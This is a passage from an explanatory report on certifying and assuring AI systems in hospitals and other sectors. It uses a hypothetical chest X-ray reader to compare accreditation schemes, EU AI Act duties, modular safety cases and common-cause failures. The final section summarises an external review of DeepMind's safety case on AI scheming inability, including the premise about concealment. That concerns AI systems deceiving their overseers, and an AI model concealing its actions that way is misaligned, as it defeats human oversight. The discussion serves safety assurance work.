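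Hospital B could probably meet the new duty with a suitable course, without checking whether the junior doctor can recognise a wrong output. Article 26 is more demanding because it requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement will apply to AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray reader, from August 2028.

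### Training as oversight, and training as blame

Palmieri and colleagues argue that the Act's other safeguards depend on training. Developers must explain how a high-risk system works, and people must be able to oversee it, but neither duty achieves much if those people can't interpret its output or recognise when to override it. This seems right, and the automation-bias trials lend it some support, but they also show that people can complete a course and still follow bad advice.

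Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, worry about who takes the blame when a system that workers have been trained to use fails. They imagine a forklift driver who has trained on a vehicle with AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake does not engage. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They insist that responsibility must rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology.

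Doctors have a similar concern. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that clinicians are held accountable if they follow an AI and a patient comes to harm, and also if they depart from standard protocols. Clinicians are therefore safest following the software only when it agrees with what they would have done anyway, which removes much of its value. In Choudhury's survey of 265 US clinicians, some suggested asking patients to sign waivers, which would move the risk to the people with the least control over the software.

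Training can make this worse if staff lack the time or authority to act on it. Once the junior doctor has signed the training log, the hospital can point to the signature after an accident, even if the doctor was looking after six sicker patients when the alert arrived.

The mock night shift described earlier is a fair way to tell poor performance from poor design. The hospital could give ten trained doctors a realistic workload and the same planted error. If one doctor misses it, that doctor may need coaching, but if eight do, the hospital should change the display or the staffing, or have a radiologist read those films. Training would not make it safe for a collapsed-lung alert to wait until the next hourly check.

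## Certifying the organisation that uses the system

When a regulator approves the X-ray reader, it examines only the product. The approval doesn't cover Hospital B's night rota, its portable machines or its training of junior doctors, though a problem with any of them can leave a collapsed lung untreated. Several bodies have therefore begun to certify the organisations that deploy AI systems as well. Aviation has long required airlines to hold their own certificate in addition to using approved aircraft.

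### What an inspector looks at

The schemes for hospitals use different wording, but an inspector who wanted to know whether a hospital can run AI safely would look at six things:

- **An inventory** of every AI system in use, with its version, purpose and start date, and the person responsible for it.
- **A committee** that decides which systems to buy, restrict and retire, and includes people with clinical and technical knowledge.
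- **Local validation** of each system on the hospital's own cases.
- **Monitoring**, with limits that the hospital set beforehand and records of what staff did when a system crossed one.
- **Training** for the people who use, supervise and maintain the systems.
- **The power to switch a system off**, held by a named person who can use it at any hour.

The inspector can check each item by reading a document or by asking for a demonstration. Asking the night manager to suspend the software takes longer than reading the policy on suspending it, but it can reveal that nobody on the night shift has the password.

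### ARCH-AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) started its programme for radiology facilities, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), in June 2024. ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* lists the criteria. A site needs a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, and an inventory of the models it uses on patients. Cybersecurity or compliance staff must have input before any model goes live. The site must document which scans go to each model, how it trains users, and how local experts test the model on local data. It must also register for Assess-AI, ACR's monitoring registry, and have some means of monitoring performance.

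The evidence is the site's own attestation that it meets the criteria. The College then gives the site a badge for its waiting room. In ISO's terms, this is closer to a first-party declaration than to certification. The criteria set no minimum accuracy, number of test cases or frequency of monitoring, and they mention no fee or expiry date. Coombs and colleagues describe them as "intentionally not prescriptive", so that each organisation can fit them to its own circumstances.

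An undated article in Radiology Business put membership at 22 health systems with 965 facilities, and more than 50 further systems were preparing to join. The University Hospital of Bern later became the first participant outside the US, according to ACR. But AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the Assess-AI registry had only 171 facilities, across 26 health systems, in June 2026. Even if all 171 also had the ARCH-AI badge, they would be fewer than a fifth of the 965. This gap suggests that many facilities with the badge were not yet sending the registry any data, perhaps because the criterion only requires a site to *register* for Assess-AI.

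The College meant ARCH-AI to be temporary. It plans to retire the badge once it has a formal accreditation programme (certification, in ISO's terms), according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. ACR accreditation involves peer review, so the College first needs enough practices experienced with a technology and enough experts to review them.

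The College announced the new programme on 1 December 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that it will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, so nobody holds the accreditation yet. The programme will assess governance, security, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and will cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. It builds on a professional guideline that the College approved in May 2026. In the guideline, the College tells facilities to define "stop rules", according to a College press release reposted by The ICE Community. The ARCH-AI criteria are vaguer on this point and mention only a policy for "sunsetting" models.

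### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

The Joint Commission, best known for accrediting American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body. They called the guidance an "initial, high-level document", and in June 2026 the Commission turned it into a voluntary certification.

Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists five areas that the standards cover: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Commission does not accredit it. CHAI's playbooks explain how to prepare, and cover oversight committees, impact assessments and vendor supervision. The article gives no fee or period of validity for the certification.

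The Commission does not certify individual products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy and Bookman, the programme also does not judge whether a use of AI is appropriate. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate even if its AI system for reading X-rays missed too many collapsed lungs, as long as the hospital had sound procedures for detecting the problem.

Hackensack Meridian Health received the first certificate in August 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Its medical informatics chief said that the health system had been refining its AI governance for years, so the certificate recognised work already well under way. It is unclear how many organisations have been certified since.

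Another American accreditor, URAC, has its own scheme. At about the same time, it awarded its first three accreditations for AI in health care to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. It sets requirements for a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set its aims, check whether it is meeting them and correct itself. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. The standard also lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

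An outside auditor examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Certifiers must follow separate rules. The price depends mainly on how many days the audit takes, so larger and more complex organisations pay more.

Two features make these certificates easy to misread. The organisation chooses the scope, so a hospital could certify its radiology department and leave out the AI in its emergency department. It also sets its own performance targets. An auditor checks that hospital B has a target for the X-ray reader and follows it up, but the standard doesn't specify how many collapsed lungs the software may miss.

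Software companies can hold the certificate too. Net Health (2026), which sells software to healthcare providers, announced its certification in June. A hospital that buys from a certified company knows something about how the company manages AI, but the certificate doesn't cover what happens on the hospital's wards.

### Hospital B is inspected

Suppose hospital B applies to a stricter scheme than any of these, in which inspectors visit and test what they have read. The hospital requires the X-ray reader to catch 90% of collapsed lungs. The visit might go like this:

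| Item | What the hospital presents | What the inspector does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of nine AI systems | Compares it with purchasing records and finds a tenth, inside the software that allocates beds | Correct within a month |
| Committee | Minutes of four meetings | Looks for a decision that somebody disliked, and finds a purchase that the committee refused | Pass |
| Monitoring | A monthly chart of errors | Picks an alarm from March and follows what staff did about it | Pass |
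| Training | A log signed by every night doctor | Gives three of the doctors films with planted errors | Pass, with coaching for one |
| Switching off | A policy that names the night manager | Asks the manager at 1 a.m. to suspend the software, which takes four minutes | Pass |
| Local validation | A report that the software caught 128 of 139 collapsed lungs, or 92% | Asks which machines took the films | Certification blocked |

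Only 21 of the 139 films in the validation report came from portable machines, which take about 60% of the hospital's chest films. The technician collected the films from the daytime list, when most patients can walk to a fixed machine. The report looks sound despite this gap, because 139 cases are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points and the 92% result is above the target.

The software caught 112 of the 118 collapsed lungs on fixed machines (95%) and 16 of the 21 on portable ones (76%). If collapsed lungs are equally common on both, the sensitivity for the hospital's real mix of films is about

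0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 76% = 84%

With so few portable films, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 73% to 95%, so the hospital doesn't know whether the software meets its target.

Hospital B could truthfully have attested to the ARCH-AI criterion on testing, because it has a documented process in which local experts assess the model on local data. Someone would discover the mistake only by asking where the films came from.

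One option is for the hospital to collect more portable films. Measuring a sensitivity of 76% to within 5 points takes about 280 cases of collapsed lung, and hospital B sees about 240 a year on portable machines, so this would take about fourteen months. The result might only confirm that the software isn't good enough.

Alternatively, the hospital could ask for a certificate that covers only its fixed machines. The software's sensitivity on those is probably between 91% and 99%, which meets the target. Every portable film would go straight to a radiologist, so the hospital would have to pay for one to be on call at night. The managers may have bought the software to avoid that expense.

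### What hospitals already have, and what they lack

Hospitals with a general accreditation may already meet some of these requirements. In *How hospital accreditation requirements bridge enablers for AI readiness*, Bellei, Debon and colleagues (2026) compared the manual of Brazil's national hospital accreditor, ONA, with a 2024 review of factors that help or hinder AI in hospitals. They sorted these factors into people, process, information and technology, then looked for rules in the manual that would build the same abilities.

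They found a good deal of overlap. ONA requires hospitals to define responsibilities, write policies and keep a plan for treating risks, all of which an AI committee could use. A team from several disciplines must set the criteria for acquiring new technology, and hospitals must identify what training their staff need. At the second of ONA's three levels, hospitals also need a systematic way to collect and analyse results, which they could extend to monitoring an AI system for changes in performance.

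The manual was not written for AI, however, and Bellei and colleagues say that accredited hospitals would still need AI-specific validation procedures and policies. An ONA certificate would therefore not have protected hospital B from its faulty sample of films. The analysis also compares only two documents and includes no data on how hospitals behave. The researchers suggest that AI projects in unaccredited hospitals may start in isolated departments and lack support from senior management. This is plausible but untested, and they call for studies comparing accredited and unaccredited hospitals.

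The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management* (Marathe, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) includes a Norwegian study by Ranjbar and colleagues that measured hospital practice against ISO/IEC 42001. The main barriers were fragmented data systems and technical debt, meaning old software and past shortcuts that make every change difficult. A committee can't fix either by adopting a policy. A Swedish study in the same review mapped how healthcare providers check imaging AI and concluded that the vendor's own validation was not enough to ensure local safety.

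In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 17 internal documents to trace how a hospital in Hebei, China, introduced three AI systems over 18 months. The systems questioned patients before appointments, supported decisions about cancer treatment and monitored drug levels. The hospital suspended one of them because nobody had settled who had the authority to update it. Tian and colleagues argue that hospitals develop the capacity to govern AI largely by running it, whereas international standards often assume that the capacity already exists.

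This is one hospital's account of itself. Its figures, such as more than 24,000 completed patient interactions, measure use, not benefit. But if the argument is right, an inspector who visits before launch can find little more than good intentions. It would make sense to give hospital B a provisional certificate for the first few months and send the inspector back once there are real alarms, updates and disagreements to examine.

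### The objections, and how the schemes reply

The most obvious worry is that a hospital can write a policy, appoint a committee and sign the attestation without getting any better at noticing a fault. ARCH-AI is particularly exposed to this because it doesn't require a site visit. The College replies partly that flexible criteria suit very different sites, and partly that ARCH-AI is a step towards something more formal. "You don't just build accreditation overnight," Tessa Cook, who chairs its informatics commission, told the June conference. That is a fair defence of starting with a badge, but patients who see the badge in a waiting room have no way of knowing that it rests on the site's own attestation.

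Small hospitals may also be shut out. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) points out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Under the Joint Commission's guidance, each would need executives who know enough about AI to lead a committee, and would have to keep measuring accuracy, errors and fairness between groups of patients. The organisations listed in ACR's *ARCH AI* are mostly large health systems and teaching hospitals, such as the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic.

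The people running the schemes respond that they had small sites in mind. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission's leaders say their certification should work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. The College's chief executive wants rural and small practices to have the same access to its monitoring programmes as large ones. Coombs and colleagues add that most of the staff time goes into launching a system and handling later changes such as scanner upgrades, and that shared dashboards reduce the work in between.

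Flexible wording can reduce a small hospital's paperwork, but the hospital may still have too few cases to validate the software quickly. A hospital that takes 4,000 chest films a year, with collapsed lungs on 2% of them, sees 80 cases a year and needs 21 months to collect the 139 required for one validation. Exempting it from local validation would remove the most informative part of the inspection. It would be better for several small hospitals with similar machines and patients to validate the software together.

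The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown that these certificates reduce harm. Marathe and colleagues searched three databases and included 23 studies of AI in hospital quality, safety and accreditation. Several examine AI as a tool for quality work, such as auditing whether radiologists passed on urgent findings. None compares harm at hospitals with and without an AI certificate, and the reviewers found little high-quality comparative evidence of any kind. The schemes are too new for this lack of evidence to show that they fail, and their criteria address known problems, such as models that perform worse at a new site.

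Hospitals with years of preparation behind them, such as Hackensack Meridian, will tend to apply for certification first, and they would probably have fewer failures even without it. Comparing certified hospitals with the rest therefore won't show whether certification reduces failures. The College could learn more from its accreditation pilot by inspecting the ten sites in random order and measuring, before and after each inspection, how long staff take to notice a planted fault and switch the system off. Ten sites are far too few to reveal a change in deaths or injuries, but they might be enough to show whether preparing for an inspection makes staff quicker to act.

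## Certifying an arrangement of several organisations

Suppose hospital B corrects its sampling mistake and passes the inspection. It then holds a certificate for how it runs AI, and the X-ray reader is separately approved as a medical device. The integrator that carries alerts to the image archive has neither, and the company that makes the X-ray machines may not know the software exists. Nobody has checked whether the four organisations' commitments, taken together, provide safe care for a patient at night.

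### What the certificate would contain

A certificate for the whole arrangement would have to set out:

- the use, such as alerting staff to collapsed lungs on films from hospital B's fixed machines;
- the software version, its settings, the archive and the machines, and who is responsible for each;
- the claim, for example that a doctor examines at least 90% of the films that show a collapsed lung within 30 minutes;
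- the assumptions behind the claim, and who keeps each one true;
- an expiry date, and the changes that would suspend the certificate sooner.

No scheme today appears to certify an arrangement of several organisations. Hospital schemes certify how an organisation governs its AI, and regulators approve products. Guidance on safety cases often doesn't cover the whole arrangement either. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers one autonomous system up to its release, but not how to keep it safe in operation or the extra problems that arise when several autonomous systems collaborate.

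It is also unclear who would hold the certificate. The developer knows the software best but can't control ten hospitals' night rotas. If all the parties held it jointly, each could wait for another to act. The hospital is probably the best candidate, because it chooses which films go through the software and can switch it off, but it would need contracts that entitle it to information from the other parties.

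Offshore oil offers a precedent. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required whoever runs an installation to write a safety case for all of it, including contractors' work. The regulator must accept the case before the installation can operate. However, an oil company can dictate terms to its contractors, whereas a hospital has much less power over a software company or an X-ray machine manufacturer.

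Most regulators have avoided the question of a single holder. They give each party its own duties and then try to connect them.

### Linked approvals in aviation

An airline flight in Europe depends on at least five kinds of approval. A design organisation obtains a certificate for the aircraft type, and an approved manufacturer builds each aircraft to that design. An approved maintenance organisation services it, and authorised staff sign it back into service. The airline holds an operator's certificate, and each pilot has a licence with a rating for that type.

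The designer's paperwork connects these approvals. It includes maintenance instructions, the minimum training for pilots of that type, and a list of equipment that can be out of order at take-off. An airline writes its own equipment list, which can be stricter than the designer's but not looser. Fault reports go back to the designer, and if the aviation authority orders a repair, every airline with the affected aircraft must carry it out. The airline must also make sure its aircraft, maintenance and crews have valid approvals, so its certificate comes closest to covering the whole arrangement.

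Under this model, the X-ray reader's developer would write the minimum training for junior doctors, and the regulator would approve it along with the software. No hospital could use the software at night with untrained staff. The ten hospitals would no longer each have to work out what a doctor needs to know about portable films.

The 737 MAX crashes showed that the links are only as good as the information passed along them. Aviation also has advantages over hospitals, because there are few types of airliner, they change slowly, and the same authorities oversee nearly everyone involved. A hospital's suppliers may answer to different regulators or to none.

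The EU has kept AI in aviation within this system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it leaves the existing aviation authorities and approval procedures in place.

### Paired safety cases in English hospitals

England's health service has two matching standards for the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case.

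The hospital bases its safety documents on the developer's. Suppose the X-ray reader's developer records that the software may miss collapsed lungs on portable films, and lists "a radiologist reads every portable film" as the safeguard. The developer can't provide that safeguard, so Hospital B's safety officer has to find out whether a radiologist is available at night. If not, the officer has to choose another safeguard or keep the software from being used on those films. The hospital then records hazards of its own, such as a junior doctor who is also looking after six sicker patients.

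This division is sensible because each party argues about what it can control. It doesn't produce a certificate, because neither standard requires an outside certifier and each organisation approves its own case. A short-staffed hospital could copy the developer's hazards into its own log and add nothing. The work also multiplies when every hospital writes its own case, as the NHS chest-scan programme found.

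A supplier can also fall outside both cases. The maker of the X-ray machines neither built the software that reads the images nor uses it, so its engineers have no reason to examine how a change to the images would affect the software.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a *licensed operator*, which can be the same company, must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

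Some self-driving cars will still have a person in the driving seat. Prosecutors generally won't be able to charge that person for how the car drove itself, but the person must take over after a proper warning. This is a deliberate change from cases like the Tempe crash, where the safety driver faced the criminal charge.

The Act also makes it an offence for the entity or the operator to withhold safety information from the regulator or give false information. This matters when responsibility is divided between companies, because one that knows of a fault may be tempted to let its partner discover it.

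A single set of safety principles is meant to guide decisions before and after a vehicle goes into service. The government consulted on a draft in 2026. The industry association ITS UK supports the draft and says in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) that it covers obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, staying within the vehicle's operating limits and protecting vulnerable road users. The principles were still a draft in September, so there is no experience yet of how well the full scheme works.

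Passenger services also require a local decision about whether to consent to them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses what authorities should consider in making it, including congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety and how the vehicles deal with the emergency services. Someone who knows London's streets is more likely than an engineer at a test track to foresee that a car that drives well can still block a fire engine.

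The handover between the car and the operator may be the weak point. If a car stops in a tunnel and its message never reaches the operator, the self-driving entity can point out that the car stopped safely, and the operator can point out that it received no call for help. The two companies need to agree beforehand which of them has to notice when a car loses contact.

### The AI Act's division of duties

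The EU's AI Act gives most of the work on a high-risk system to the developer. The developer must assess the system against the Act's requirements, document it and write instructions for its use. The deployer doesn't need a certificate, but it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and stop using it if it may be dangerous.

A deployer must ensure that the input data is suitable, but only "to the extent" that it controls that data, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The duties to keep logs have the same limit. If the machines' manufacturer decides how the images look and the integrator stores the logs, it isn't clear that either duty falls on anyone.

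The law also treats a deployer, such as a hospital, as a developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use. The original developer must then help the hospital comply. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a developer that refuses.

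However, a developer owes no such help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot for a high-risk medical use could therefore take on all the developer's duties without any right to the developer's documents.

The Act also requires written agreements between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. This requirement wouldn't cover the X-ray machines, because their manufacturer supplies the hospital, not the developer.

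Many existing systems will escape the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 for stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI in products. If a developer has sold even one X-ray reader in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, so the Act wouldn't require a hospital using that design to assign competent overseers. The exemption ends when the developer changes the design significantly, which gives it a reason to delay major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

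| Scheme | Who holds what | What connects the parties | What can fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Designer, manufacturer, maintenance firm and airline each hold an approval; pilots hold licences | The designer's instructions and minimum training | Facts that the designer leaves out |
| English health standards | Developer and hospital each write a safety case | The developer's list of hazards and safeguards | Suppliers outside both cases |
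| Automated Vehicles Act | The self-driving entity answers for an authorised vehicle; the operator holds a licence | Common safety principles and a duty to disclose | The handover from car to operator |
| AI Act | The developer assesses the system; the deployer has duties but no certificate | Instructions for use and written agreements | Data and logs that neither controls |

### A modular case for the X-ray reader

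Gaps like these are easier to find if each party writes down what it needs from the others. In a *modular assurance case*, each organisation argues for its own part and states the assumptions its guarantees depend on. Another party's guarantee must then *discharge* each assumption (show that it holds).

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) give each party a different top-level claim to support. The supplier argues that a component has certain safety properties, the manufacturer argues that the whole product is safe enough for its intended use, and the operator argues that it is safe enough as they actually use it. Adler and Klaes prefer such arguments to the traditional approach, in which engineers pick safety measures from a table according to how reliable a function must be. At the strictest level, a safety function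 can fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Common image classifiers are wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, even after many of the usual precautions, so somebody has to explain how the rest of the system compensates for these errors.

Suppose hospital B chose the narrower certificate, with the X-ray reader handling films from fixed machines and a radiologist reading the portable ones. The claim is that a doctor examines at least 90% of the fixed-machine films that show a collapsed lung within 30 minutes. A small case might have these modules:

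| Party | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Version 4.2.1 flags 92% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of other films, within a minute | Films come only from fixed machines, which process images as they did during local validation |
| Integrator | 99% of alerts reach the doctor's usual screen within ten minutes | The hospital gives a week's notice of changes to the archive |
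| Archive technicians | Only films from fixed machines go to the software; the integrator gets a week's notice of archive changes | None that depends on another party |
| Night staff | A trained doctor opens 99% of alerts within ten minutes and examines the film | Alerts appear on the usual screen, and there are no more than five a night |

The times add up to 21 minutes, which is within the limit. Under the hospital's old rule of checking on the hour, the total could have reached 71 minutes, so the case would have exposed that problem before a patient came to harm. If failures at each stage are independent, the percentages multiply to 92% × 99% × 99%, or about 90.2%, which is just enough. If the developer had guaranteed exactly 90%, the hospital would have been left with about 88%.

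An assessor can now go through the assumptions one at a time. The technicians' guarantees cover the restriction to fixed machines and the notice of archive changes. The integrator's guarantee covers the screen. If the fixed machines take 20 films a night, the software will flag one or two on average, so five is a comfortable limit.

Nobody is responsible for the remaining assumption, that the machines process images as they did during local validation. The developer has no access to the machines, the integrator moves films without examining them, and the technicians look after the archive. The manufacturer can update the image software under its maintenance contract without telling anyone who works with the X-ray reader. An update that sharpened the images could double the error rate even if all four parties kept their promises.

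The hospital could make someone responsible for the assumption by changing the maintenance contract to require the manufacturer to announce updates and a named technician to test the reader after each one. Or the technicians could set the archive to check the software version recorded with each film and send any film with an unfamiliar version to a radiologist. Adler and Klaes take a similar approach to assumptions that no component can satisfy. If an infrared camera can't detect workers through certain clothing, the rules for using the machine have to restrict what the workers wear.

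*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends modular cases to general-purpose AI. It uses much the same modules as McDermid and colleagues' sketch and adds one for ethical trade-offs. But the developer's module can be hard to obtain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable models don't currently supply component safety cases that their customers could build on. No official European standard fills the gap either. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not, as of October 2026, asked for standards for general-purpose models.

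### Two safeguards that share a data feed

The multiplication above assumed that the parties fail independently. That assumption also needs someone responsible for it, because if it is wrong, the arrangement can look several times safer than it is.

Suppose hospital B has two ways of catching the X-ray reader's harmful errors. An automatic monitor misses 5% of them, and staff miss 10%. If the two fail independently, both will miss

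5% × 10% = 0.5%

or 5 errors in every 1,000. But the monitor and the staff both receive their information through the image archive. Suppose that feed is down 2% of the time, and that neither safeguard catches anything while it is down. The rest of the time they miss errors at the rates above. If the feed is down for a fraction *d* of the time, and the monitor and staff miss fractions *m* and *s* when it is working, the share of errors that get past both is

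d + (1 − d) × m × s

which here is 2% + 98% × 0.5%, or about 2.5%. Now 25 errors in every 1,000 get through instead of 5, and 20 of them happen while the feed is down.

The total depends slightly on how the hospital measured the two rates. If the 5% and 10% already include errors missed during outages, the safeguards' miss rates are lower than that when the feed is working, and the total is about 2.2%, still more than four times the figure for independent safeguards.

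The formula also helps the hospital decide what to spend money on. Training that halved the staff's miss rate to 5% would reduce the total only from 2.5% to about 2.2%. Halving the downtime would reduce it to about 1.5%. The archive could also send a test signal every minute and set off an alarm if one failed to arrive, so that staff knew to read films directly at the X-ray machine. If they caught 90% of the errors caused by downtime that way, the total would fall to about 0.7%.

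Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Hawkins and colleagues expect safety engineers to look for such failures throughout development, but they are harder to find when the safeguards belong to different organisations. The monitor's supplier can truthfully report a 5% miss rate and the hospital a 10% one, and only somebody who reads both cases will notice that both safeguards depend on the same feed. An assessor should therefore ask every party for a list of what it depends on, including power, networks, clocks, cloud providers and general-purpose models, and look for anything that appears on more than one list.

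The ten hospitals may also share dependencies. If they all run the X-ray reader through the same cloud provider, one outage would leave them all short of radiologists on the same night. Hospital B's plan to borrow a radiologist from hospital A would then fail, because hospital A would be short too.

### When to suspend or reopen a certificate

A certificate describes an arrangement on the day of the assessment, so it needs rules for what happens when the arrangement changes. *Suspending* the certificate means the hospital immediately stops relying on the software for the affected use. *Reopening* it means an assessor re-examines part of the case by a deadline while the use continues. Suspension makes sense when a change breaks an assumption that the claim depends on and the hospital has no safe substitute.

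| Event | Effect on the certificate | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the network | Reopen the developer's module and the local validation; the hospital keeps the old version meanwhile | Developer |
| An X-ray machine gets new image software | Suspend for that machine until a technician has tested the reader on its films | Machine manufacturer |
| The hospital cuts its night staff | Reopen the staff module; suspend night use if alerts wait longer than ten minutes | Hospital |
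| The archive feed is down more often than the case allows | Reopen every module that depends on the feed | Integrator |
| Monitoring results stop arriving | Suspend if they don't resume within a month | Hospital |
| A patient comes to serious harm and nobody knows why | Suspend the same use at every hospital with that version | Whoever finds out first |
| The developer stops supporting the product | Reopen at once, with a date for withdrawal | Developer |

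The modules limit how much has to stop when one guarantee fails. If hospital B cuts its night staff, the other nine hospitals can carry on. But all ten certificates depend on the developer's guarantee, so the certifier needs a register of who uses the software to know whom to call if that guarantee turns out to be false. After a change to the software, metadata can show which test results still hold, but the certifier must also decide whether the parties' guarantees are still compatible.

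The AI Act has some of these triggers. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current deployer. For systems that keep learning, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for stand-alone systems. The certifier must suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer doesn't correct it in time. But most stand-alone high-risk systems have no certificate, because their developers assess them internally. These certificates also cover the developer's system, so a cut in the night staff wouldn't reopen one.

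Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguing that a change is safe by showing that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers will implement and deploy it correctly, and that the organisation handles changes well enough. When several organisations are involved, the last condition often fails. For example, the developer may test an update thoroughly but announce it in an email to someone who has left the hospital.

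Suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications use another company's language model, which that company may update outside the application owner's control. The owner can't freeze the version that the assessor examined. A certifier could insist on a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice before it changes. If the supplier refuses, the certificate should depend on an automatic daily test, and the certificate holder should expect it to be suspended often.

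### What the critics say about assurance cases

The standard warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case, the defence ministry's project team had managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. An official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors, which none of the three organisations had prevented, and that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work.

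Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but acknowledge that these can turn into paperwork that does little for safety, and that critics complain there is no robust evidence that requiring them works. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at its Windscale plant, and other industries followed, usually after disasters of their own. They did so mainly because the idea seemed sensible. It still does, but even after sixty years it has not had a good test.

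Critics also object that a case can be persuasive while relying on an unstated assumption. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of the argument to be strict enough that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. This usually requires an extra claim that the list of subclaims is complete. In the X-ray case, it would be "nothing outside these four modules can stop a doctor from examining the film in time". Once written out, this claim is plainly doubtful, and an assessor will ask about power cuts and the X-ray machines. The method makes assumptions harder to overlook, but it can't guarantee that anyone will think of the right one.

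Another problem is confirmation bias, since the people who write a case are trying to show that their system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. They also suggest weighing each piece of evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. One measure compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

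[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A signed training log is likely to exist whether or not the night doctors can recognise a wrong output. If the probability of a log is 95% when they can and 90% when they can't, its weight as evidence that they can is only 0.03. If competent doctors have a 90% chance of passing a test with planted errors and the others have a 30% chance, a pass has a weight of 0.5. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend judging them as low, medium or high, but even rough guesses show that the training log is nearly worthless as evidence of skill.

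Outside review is another protection, but it takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. The reviewers found that DeepMind's argument depended on a doubtful premise, that an AI would need great skill at concealment to cause severe harm. As a counterexample, they cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update disrupted about 8.5 million computers without any concealment. At four person-months each, separate reviews for ten hospitals would take one person more than three years. A hospital's case should be simpler than DeepMind's, and reviewers would need to examine the developer's module only once, but the work involved is still a strong reason to share modules.

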